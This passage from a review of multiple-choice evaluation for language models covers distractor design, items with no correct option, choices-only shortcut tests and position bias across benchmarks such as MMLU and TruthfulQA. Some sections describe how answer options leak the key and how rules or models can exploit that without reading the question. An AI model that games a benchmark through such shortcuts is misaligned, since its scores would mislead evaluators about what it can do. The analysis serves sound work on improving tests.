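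To avoid distractors that were arguably second right answers, the researchers used a sentence as a distractor only if three Korean spell checkers all accepted it, and as the correct answer only if all three flagged it. These requirements and a rule against disputed spellings removed 252 of 1,002 candidates. They then drew distractors either from an easy pool of shorter, simpler sentences or from the full pool. The table gives raw accuracy.

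| Model | Easy pool: 4 options | 100 options | Full pool: 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.857 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 0.717 |
| A.X-4.0 | 0.977 | 0.951 | 0.890 | 0.566 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 0.989 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 0.998 | 0.714 | 0.812 | 0.140 |

An appendix to the paper gives 0.827 instead of 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro. Going from 4 to 100 options lowered the scores of the first three models by less than three points with easy distractors, but by between 13 and 32 points with the full pool, which included some options that were hard to reject. Scores fell gradually as the lists grew longer. After correction for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.71 at the five list lengths.

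HyperCLOVA X scored higher than A.X-4.0 with four options from the full pool, but with a hundred options it got less than half of A.X-4.0's score.

Lee and Son identify two ways models fail on long lists. The Gemini models mostly confused one sentence with another, and their answers were spread over the list much as the correct answers were. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE tended to default to early options. The first ten positions held about a tenth of the correct answers, but HyperCLOVA X chose from them about 63% of the time and EXAONE about 41%. These two models' low scores are therefore partly due to a failure to search the list, which makes the scores a poor measure of how well the models know Korean spelling.

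Longer lists of options also make longer prompts, so as a check Lee and Son added irrelevant text to prompts of every length. The text made little difference to the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but adding English prose lowered HyperCLOVA X's accuracy with a hundred easy options by up to 48 points. Long or distracting prompts therefore can't explain the general decline, though they may explain some of the decline in HyperCLOVA X.

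If A.X-4.0's failures to reject distractors were independent, the elimination formula fitted to its four-option score would predict a score of about 0.13 with a hundred options from the full pool. It scored 0.566, so its failures were probably concentrated on certain faulty sentences. Treating the 30 sentences as a sample gives its corrected score a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.74. With only 30 errors to find, the interval remains wide even after thousands of reshuffles.

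Research on tests for people has often favoured fewer options. In 2005, Michael Rodriguez published a meta-analysis of 80 years of studies and concluded that three options are enough for most items. Test writers seldom write more than two distractors that people choose, and shorter items leave time for more questions. Exam time doesn't limit models, and Lee and Son had hundreds of checked sentences to draw on. But Rodriguez's point about unused distractors also applies to models, as the small losses on the easy pool show.

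### Closer options, and when they stop being wrong

Zheng and colleagues provide the cleanest test of closer distractors because they kept the passages and correct answers the same. One version drew all six distractors from idioms unlike the correct answer, and another drew them from the correct answer's ten nearest neighbours. Three university students answered 200 passages in each version, and models from 2019 answered the full sets.

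| | Distractors unlike the key | Mixed | Near neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Best model | 82.0% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

Closer distractors lowered the people's score by 15.4 points and the best model's by 15.8. The gap between them hardly changed, from 15.6 points to 16.0, and the three models kept the same order. If closer distractors had exposed a shallow understanding that only the models had, the gap should have widened more.

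Byun and Choi got similar results with newer models when they replaced the wrong options in MMLU with ones that their own model had written. They tested 21 language models on both versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell by about five points on average, but the models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two versions (1 means an identical order).

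The new distractors also narrowed the gap between some strong and weak models. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 78.9% to 72.0%, while the weaker Vicuna-7B fell only from 48.7% to 46.4%. Some of the new distractors may have been defensible answers, which would hurt the stronger model more because it would otherwise have answered more questions correctly. Alternatively, the stronger model may have seen the original questions in training and remembered their options. Human raters generally judged the distractors incorrect, which counts against the first explanation but does not rule out a few defensible distractors.

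There is some evidence that better distractors separate stronger from weaker test-takers more clearly. Lee, Kim and Jo gave 15 college students 40 computing questions with distractors from several models. They calculated a discrimination index, the share of the stronger half who answered correctly minus the share of the weaker half who did. The index was 0.212 for distractors from their model, which was trained on students' choices, and 0.119 for GPT-4o's. Stronger students chose GPT-4o's distractors 22 times and weaker students chose them 23 times, so these distractors hardly separated the groups. The counts for the trained model's distractors were 39 and 47. With only 15 students, a few different choices could change the result.

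Harder distractors are clearly useful when models score close to 100%, because lower scores leave room for models to differ. The evidence that they measure finer understanding is weaker. In ChID and the MMLU experiment, harder distractors lowered scores but left comparisons between test-takers much the same. The hundred-option test changed the ranking, but the models that fell furthest also had trouble with long lists.

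As distractors get closer to the correct answer, more of them are arguably correct too. Zheng and colleagues measured this by asking five people to label pairs of idioms at each level of similarity.

| Cosine similarity | Same meaning | Similar but not interchangeable | Unrelated or opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.65 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.65–0.70 | 0.4% | 52.8% | 46.8% |
| 0.70–0.75 | 12.0% | 57.2% | 30.8% |
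| 0.75–0.80 | 29.2% | 53.6% | 17.2% |
| 0.80–0.85 | 53.6% | 42.8% | 3.6% |

The synonym rates rise steeply just above the limit of 0.70. If an item had three distractors from the 0.65–0.70 band, the chance that at least one was a true synonym of the key would be about 1%. With three from the next band up, it would be 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. Even below the limit, two idioms that are not always interchangeable may both fit a particular sentence. For example, in the passage about people who were scared to show up, an option that means living alone away from the crowd is not obviously wrong.

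Agreement among the students fell from 0.953 to 0.791 on the near-neighbour version, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students may have made more mistakes, or more items may have had two defensible answers. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Slang definitions would have the same problem. For "bruddah", a language model asked for a believable distractor might write "a friendly way to address a close male friend". A test-taker who chose this defensible answer would lose the point. Lee, Kim and Jo similarly found that some of their own model's distractors were too close to the correct answer. Byun and Choi report that when the correct answer was "all of these", their model sometimes wrote false options, although the other options should all be true.

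### Items with no correct option

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite fault, an item whose options are all wrong. In one example, the problem is 0 + 0, the only options are 1 and 4, and the model is instructed to reply solely with A or B. A model passes if it says that neither option is right or gives the correct answer anyway. They tried three versions of the prompt, one with a warning that the answer might be missing, one with no hint, and one with an instruction to choose regardless. As a control, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one. The table gives the results on addition problems.

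| Model | Control: correct choices | Both wrong: warning | Both wrong: no hint | Both wrong: told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, before preference training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 89.1% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

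GPT-4o almost always picked a wrong sum, even though it could add. In another test, where the options were unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one, while Llama 3.1-405B and the earlier version of Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. The drop in the last two rows of the table suggests that training on human preferences can make a model more willing to follow a faulty instruction. But a version of DeepSeekMath-7B trained that way passed every time.

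These results reflect instruction-following as much as judgement, since a model told to choose no matter what is doing what the user wants when it returns a letter. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. Llama 3.1-405B passed 42.5% of the time with the original prompt but 80.2% on average over six similar ones. The models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

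A model may choose an option without treating it as correct, which is important for test design. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models choose the best available option without treating it as the only correct one. Wu and Sun's slang test would give the same results in either case, because it always included the dictionary's definition and required a single letter. Evaluators can check for this by adding "none of the above", although that also changes the task.

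People also sometimes choose an answer when none of the options is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. On average, the volunteers got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and spotted 2.02 of the three faulty ones. Fourteen people missed all three faulty questions, so the other 36 must have spotted 2.8 on average. These figures suggest that the paper is wrong to conclude that over 80% of the volunteers struggled.

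## Experiments that hide the question

Hiding the stem and showing only the options is a simple way to check whether the options give the key away. The share of keys a test-taker still finds is called choices-only accuracy. On a single item from Wu and Sun's slang test, it would be 25% on average, because each wrong option is the key of another, randomly chosen entry. It is often much higher on tests with specially written distractors.

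### Prompting a model and training a classifier

Researchers can give an existing model only the options and ask it to guess, which shows how that model answers without the question. They can also train a classifier on many sets of options with the correct answers marked, then test it on new sets. The classifier can learn any regular difference between correct and wrong options, including differences that a prompted model would not use.

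Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a classifier to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had training items, they trained on those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test items and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows their results corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
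|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a repaired subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

These figures are lower bounds on how separable keys and distractors are. No classifier can beat one that always picks the option most likely to be the key given the text of all the options, but a trained classifier may fall short of that limit. Chandak and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and smaller network, which did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA but scored at chance on the ten-option benchmarks. Someone who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro's options contained no clues.

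Prompting gives a lower bound too, but usually a looser one. Qwen3-4B found 23% of MMLU-Pro's keys when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning.

### What the clues look like

The best-known clue comes from the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. The options, slightly shortened, are:

A. Nothing happens to you.
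B. You will fall in the lake.
C. You will die.
D. You'll fall in love with yourself.
E. You will fall into the lake.
F. You will drown.

Only one option can be the key, so B and E, which mean the same thing, are both ruled out. F is ruled out too, because anyone who drowns also dies, which would make C correct as well. That leaves A, C and D, and a blind guess among them has a one in three chance of being right instead of one in six. Picking the odd one out works even better, because A, the key, is the only one of the six options that doesn't name something that happens.

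In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), described both tricks and estimated that a rule combining them could score 79.6% with the question hidden. Random guessing would score 22.4% on the same questions. When Turner had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks, the rule scored 66.6%.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), by TruthfulQA's creators, explains how the flaw arose. The answers were mainly references for grading free-form replies, and many were paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognise more wordings. The original multiple-choice score used the probability of each answer, computed separately, so the model never saw the options together. The clue became usable when other evaluators started listing all the options in the prompt. The creators responded with a version in which each question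 has one true and one false answer, similar in length and format where possible.

The two-option version removed the odd one out but left other clues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as an answer's length, number of negations and amount of hedging. Judging each answer separately, the classifier told true from false 68.9% of the time, against 50% for chance. Negation mattered most. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's project page. The questions are about misconceptions, so the right reply is often "no", but a model can learn to prefer "no" without learning any of the facts.

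In other benchmarks, the clue can be the length or format of the options. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a biology question from MMLU-Pro about what bacterial cells lack. The correct answer lists six cell components, while most of the wrong options list three. In a chemistry question about entropy, the correct answer is "0" and the other nine options all have a unit, such as "2.3 J/K".

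Distractors written by language models seem to leave more of these clues. A likely reason is that the key and the distractors then have different authors, and a classifier can learn to tell their styles apart. MMLU-Pro's creators used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, and the corrected choices-only accuracy is 34%, compared with 19% for MMLU. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61% on a copy of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. The key and the distractors in that copy had the same author, so a difference in authors' styles can't be the whole explanation. A model may also write true and false statements differently.

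If a classifier recognised all six added distractors in an MMLU-Pro item, it would be choosing among four options, as in MMLU. With the same clues that gave it 39% on MMLU, it would score roughly 39% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 41% it achieved. But the two tests also have different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the added distractors.

### Removing the clues

GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag items selected for having fewer faults, shows how a repair can go wrong. Models prompted with only the options did worse on it than on HellaSwag as a whole, but the trained classifier did better, scoring 93% instead of 87%. The classifier may have done better because the selection removed items with more than one acceptable ending. In those items a distractor looks as good as the key, so removing them would make the remaining keys easier to pick out.

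Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most strengthened their six clues, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier that uses those clues then scored 52.2%, and the ranking of 14 open models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.915). The procedure targets only those six clues, so a classifier that uses other differences might still do well.

A filter based on one model's guesses may not work for a stronger model. Ovcharov (2026) tested this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times, in shuffled orders and without the question, and chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, but GPT-5.6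 scored 51.5%.

Ovcharov also tried rewriting the distractors, which lowered choices-only accuracy to 16.8%. A score below the 25% expected by chance means the distractors now looked more like keys than the keys did. This is still a weak clue, because someone who avoided the model's choice and guessed among the other three options would score about 28%.

Choices-only scores can also exceed chance when a model favors the letter that is most often correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer more often than any other letter. To remove this effect, Ovcharov put each correct answer in all four positions and averaged the results. Among the 18 models, GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points above. Two others were 8 to 11 points above, and the remaining 14 were within about three points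 of chance.

Knowledge of the law may have helped the strongest models find the keys. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor changes "minor" to "various". Anyone who knows Ukraine's civil code could recognise the key as a real legal phrase without seeing the question. A search for the options' wording in Ukrainian legislation found the key only 12.8% of the time, so copying from statutes is not enough to explain the results.

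Such recognition requires options that make sense by themselves. Ovcharov ran the same test on the four-option questions in LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, and accuracy was at chance. LEXam's options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the hidden stem.

### Working out the missing question

A model that can find the key from the options alone may still rely on the question when it sees both. For the entropy item, for example, Chandak and colleagues print the answer that Google's Gemma 3 27B gave when it saw the question and the options. It calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. It didn't use the clue that the key was the only option without a unit.

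Evans and colleagues looked for evidence that models had exploited the paraphrases in the original TruthfulQA. They reasoned that if the extra wrong options helped, capable models would score higher with them than on the two-option version. Nearly all the models scored higher on the two-option version. This is weak evidence against exploitation, because a model guessing blindly would also score much higher with two options than with five or six. The two sets of scores were closely correlated, which is somewhat better evidence that the flaw had not distorted comparisons between models.

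In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) studied how models find the correct answer without seeing the question. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers prompted the models to use any strategy necessary.

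All the models beat chance with only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model had only the options, and in 25 when it also had the question. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question, so clues in the options can't account for the whole score. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning did only slightly better with the question than without it, so the options alone could explain most of their score.

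The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces on ARC, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. In some traces, the model relied on shallow clues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns in the options or tried to guess the question. Shallow clues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers on ARC, but there was no clear link on MMLU.

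When the model proposed a question in its reasoning trace and then answered correctly, the proposed question matched the real one 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the proposed question matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that a model shown only the answer choices can succeed by using skills the test is meant to measure, as when a student with partial knowledge makes an informed guess.

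The difference between 83% and 9% doesn't show that guessing the question led the model to the key. A model might choose an option because of a shallow clue and then think of a question that fits it. If the option happened to be the key, that question would be more likely to match the real one. The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the choice. As a check, the researchers altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the key or replacing it with nonsense. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration, so the written reasoning contains some information about how they chose.

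One ARC item shows how reading a model's reasoning traces can help test writers. The question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly picked the car engine, reasoning that the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove as the correct answer, Gemini wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

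A model could also reproduce a hidden question because it saw the question in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 12 models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt matched the original. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest on 9.3%. The experiment can't separate memory from inference, because a model that has never seen a question may be able to infer it from an unusual set of options.

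The same models also answered the questions in the ordinary format. Their accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, perhaps because those questions were easier. But each model correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all the questions without being able to reconstruct them. So memory of the full question probably doesn't explain most of the scores, although a model could remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

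### How common the flaws are

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built a tool that tries to separate shallow clues from successful inference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are each given only the options, pick one and guess the question. The tool takes a majority vote of the three and reports a shortcut only if they pick the correct answer but guess the wrong question. GPT-5 also judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. On 271 items, its verdicts agreed with human annotators' 82% of the time.

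Under this definition, the tool counted only 6% of TruthfulQA's items as having a shortcut, even though the three models found 83% of the correct answers without the question. It counted 31% for HellaSwag, 34% for GoldenSwag, and 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

The 6% figure probably underestimates how many TruthfulQA items contain clues. Many of the answers repeat the question's wording. In the lake item, three of the full options mention staring at a handsome reflection, so a model can easily work out the question and still choose the odd one out, which the tool would not count as a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier could not infer any questions, but it still found clues across the benchmark.

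Lucky guesses push the count in the other direction. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would pick the correct answer on 16% of items, but they would rarely guess the question. Some of the 12% for MMLU could therefore be luck. With ten options the figure is only 3%, so luck is less likely to explain the 12% on MMLU-Pro.

If models relied heavily on shortcuts even when they could see the question, they should score higher on items that contain shortcuts. *BenchMarker* compared the accuracy of ten models on flawed and unflawed items from 12 benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 60% and 78%. SuperGPQA was an exception, with higher accuracy on items with shortcuts (53%) than on the rest (47%). Removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models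 unchanged. Items with shortcuts may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't rule out that models make some use of shortcuts, but it gives little sign that shortcuts raise scores overall.

Badly written items had a clearer effect. The tool also checks each item against 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as avoiding unclear wording and implausible wrong options. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, it found that more than 90% of items broke at least two rules. The models averaged 75% on such items and 84% on the others, and removing them moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Some of the badly written items may also have been harder for other reasons.

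*BenchMarker* also found that the share of items with an arguably correct distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The key is "zero", but a language model wrote "does not change" as a distractor. Adding distractors can therefore lower scores without testing more knowledge.

### Random and written distractors

These results suggest a trade-off, although none of the experiments tested it directly. Random distractors leave no clue when the question is hidden, but they are easy to rule out when it is shown. Written distractors may tempt someone who is trying to answer the question, but a classifier may be able to identify them by their length or style without the question. For Wu and Sun's test, this means that clues in the options alone can't explain GPT-4o's 98.9%.

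Choosing the key's nearest neighbours as distractors, as in the Chinese idiom test, doesn't fully avoid the problem. Every distractor then resembles the key, but the distractors don't necessarily resemble one another, so a solver could try to identify the key by picking the option most similar to the rest.

A test writer could instead gather four similar definitions, then choose one at random to supply the stem. Each definition would again have a one in four chance of being the key, and the distractors would be much harder to rule out than random ones. People would still have to check that no two definitions meant the same thing.

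## Experiments that move or relabel the correct option

Even when the wording of the options contains no clues to the answer, a score can be misleading if the model tends to choose options in certain places or with certain letters. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter. Researchers test for these biases by moving the correct option or changing its letter while keeping the question and the text of the options the same. Most experiments measure the two biases together because A normally comes first and D last.

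### Measuring the bias

The most direct method is to fix the key. The evaluator puts the correct answer at A in every item and runs the whole test, then repeats it with the key always at B, C and D. The usual measure is

largest difference = highest of the four accuracies − lowest of the four

A model that chose options by their content alone would score about the same each time. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues ran this test on MMLU with 11 open models in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024). The table shows the results for four of them.

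| Model | Original order | Key always A | Always B | Always C | Always D | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 | 41.2 |
| phi-2 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 6.3 |
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 11.9 |

Llama-2-7B ranked last of the 11 models with the options in their original order, but first, just ahead of Yi-34B, when every correct answer was placed at A. Its chat version, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations, was biased toward B instead.

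The largest gap, 43 points, means that Llama-2-7B answered at least 43% of the questions correctly when the correct option was at A but incorrectly when the same option was at D.

A second method needs only one run. The evaluator computes the share of questions the model got right among those whose correct answer is A, does the same for B, C and D, and reports the standard deviation of the four shares. The result is noisier, because each letter is scored on different questions.

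Counting the letters a model chooses takes even less work, but it can mislead if nobody compares the counts with the correct letters. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Chauhan assumed that the correct letters were spread roughly evenly and concluded that the system favoured D. After a correction, the system got 46 of the 50 right and still chose D 20 times. Since only four answers were wrong, at least 16 of those 20 must have been right. D was therefore the correct answer to at least 32% of the questions, and much of the apparent bias came from the system answering correctly.

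### Position or label?

To separate place from letter, researchers have to move one without the other. Take the question about Earth's core, whose options were basalt (A), iron (B), magma (C) and quartz (D). The evaluator can leave the texts where they are and reverse the letters:

D. basalt
C. iron
B. magma
A. quartz

One design reassigns the letters but leaves the answer texts in place. If a model chose "B. iron" before and now chooses "B. magma", it is choosing by letter. If it now chooses "C. iron", it is choosing either the second option or the meaning, and the evaluator has to move the texts as well to find out which. Other designs replace the letters with symbols that have no familiar order, or remove the labels altogether.

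Two early studies disagreed about why moving the correct option changes a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Chujie Zheng and colleagues argued that the main cause was the option letters. According to Alzahrani and colleagues, Zheng's team found a 27-point difference in LLaMA-30B's MMLU accuracy between having the correct answer at A and having it at D. Zheng's team also shuffled the options with their letters attached, so that a list might begin with "C. magma". If a model still prefers certain letters when they are out of their usual places, position can't be the main cause of that preference.

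Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffle on their 11 models and found it inconclusive, because the bias grew in some models and shrank in others. They then replaced the letters with rare characters and moved either the characters or the texts. The models still favoured some options over others, and the strength of this preference again changed unpredictably. They say they could not work out how much of the bias came from each source.

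Changing the labels may itself affect how a model answers. When unfamiliar symbols replaced A to D, every model's accuracy on MMLU fell and most models became more biased. A list that begins with C is also unusual for a model, since lists in its training text nearly always begin with A. If the model's choices change, the evaluator can't be sure whether the cause was the letter, the position or the unusual combination of the two.

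The distinction between a bias toward a letter and a bias toward a position makes little difference when correcting a score. Reordering the option texts while keeping the letters in order exposes both biases at once, and averaging over the reorderings offsets both. The distinction matters more for proposals to remove the letters, which would help only if the letters caused the bias.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

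The most detailed recent measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answer at each letter in turn for all 14,042 MMLU questions and tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and GPT-5.2. Each model answered in four settings, giving a letter either directly or after reasoning step by step, with either no worked examples or five. All the models ran without the "thinking" mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The table gives the largest difference in percentage points.

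| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
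| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With five examples and direct answers, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, while GPT-5.2's varied by only 2.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but although the smallest model is clearly the worst, the trend is weak among the larger ones. Averaged over the four settings, Qwen3-8B varied by 5.4 points, the much larger Qwen3-235B by 6.6 and GPT-5.2 by 4.4.

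The examples made some models much more biased. Qwen3-1.7B's bias rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues took the examples from an existing collection and suggest that their correct letters may have been unevenly spread, so a model could have picked up a preference from the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues ran a direct test, using five examples that all had the same correct letter, and report that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points. But their baseline appears to be the score on all of MMLU, while the new scores come from three hard subjects. The same models had scored about as low on those subjects with no examples, so most of the reported fall is probably due to the change of questions.

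Asking for reasoning had a more consistent effect. When Li and colleagues added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt without examples, the largest difference, averaged over the eight models, fell from 8.0 points to 3.5. However, the difference stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With five examples in the prompt, reasoning reduced the difference for every model except GPT-5.2, for which it rose from 2.2 to 8.1.

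Li and colleagues then gave the models translated MMLU questions with the same step-by-step prompt. DeepSeek-V4's scores varied by 1.6 to 3.4 points in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Qwen3-32B's varied by 2.6 points in Chinese but by 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's varied by 27.5 in Japanese. GPT-5.2's varied by 20.8 points in Chinese and by 4.1 to 6.0 in the other three languages.

Each of these figures is based on 1,425 questions. For an unbiased model that gets about 80% right, chance alone could produce a largest difference of up to about two points on average, so DeepSeek-V4's results are hard to distinguish from those of an unbiased model. Chance can't explain the 20.8-point difference, and neither can harder subject matter, because the questions are translations of one another. GPT-5.2 did much better in the other three languages, and DeepSeek-V4 had no such trouble with Chinese,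 so the result may be specific to that combination of model, language and prompt.

The claim that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias" rests on narrow evidence. For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues compared thinking and ordinary modes in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased, while DeepSeek-V4, which already had little bias, became less accurate.

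### When the content does not decide

Other research suggests that reasoning helps in fewer cases. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other answers and found that reasoning models were still susceptible to bias, though they were more robust on factual material. This may be because factual questions have answers that reasoning can find, while questions of preference may not.

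Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices with no correct answer. They offered models two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and required the reply A or B. In one of their tests, both letters stood for the same portfolio. An unbiased model should then divide its probability equally, and they measured how close it came:

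index = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model scores 1 if it splits its probability evenly across the letters and 0 if it puts it all on one letter. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of rational choice, and the models did worst on this test and one other. Yet the models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both.

Their statistical model shows how the two results fit together. Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds between the tokens. Buchanan and Foster treat position bias as a constant added to the gap between A and B. Suppose the constant is 1 in favour of A. If the portfolios are identical, the model chooses A with probability

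1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

Suppose B is better by 4 units. The gap becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and the model chooses A with probability 0.047, instead of 0.018 without the bias. The bias therefore raises the probability of choosing A by only three percentage points here, compared with 23 when the options are equally good.

If position bias affects answers mainly when a model is unsure, that would explain much of the conflict between the studies. When a question is hard, or the options are similar portfolios, the content gives the model little reason to prefer one option, so a slight preference for a position can determine the answer. Larger models would look less biased on MMLU because they are unsure less often. Reasoning would reduce the bias when it makes the model confident in an answer, but would do little when the options still seem about equal afterwards.

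No experiment here tests that whole account. Buchanan and Foster mainly used models without a thinking mode and took a single token as the reply, so their main results can't show what reasoning would have changed. A better test would ask the same models factual and preference questions, with and without reasoning, and compare questions for which the models' answers were equally uncertain.

Comparing long and short chains of reasoning is a poor substitute for moving or relabeling the correct option. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's first guesses on a character-counting task in Chinese were right 55.8% of the time, against 99.2% after reasoning. Its reasoning was 32% longer on the half of the questions where its first guesses differed more from its final answers. If position bias were stronger after long reasoning, the cause might therefore be the model's initial uncertainty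 about those questions rather than the length of its reasoning.

### Near the ceiling: the LSAT

The American law school admission test, the LSAT, has five options per question, so blind guessing scores 20%. In *Lost in the Logic* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered each of the test's logic game questions five times, with the correct option at a different letter each time. With some numbers of worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 30% when the correct option was E and 17% when it was A.

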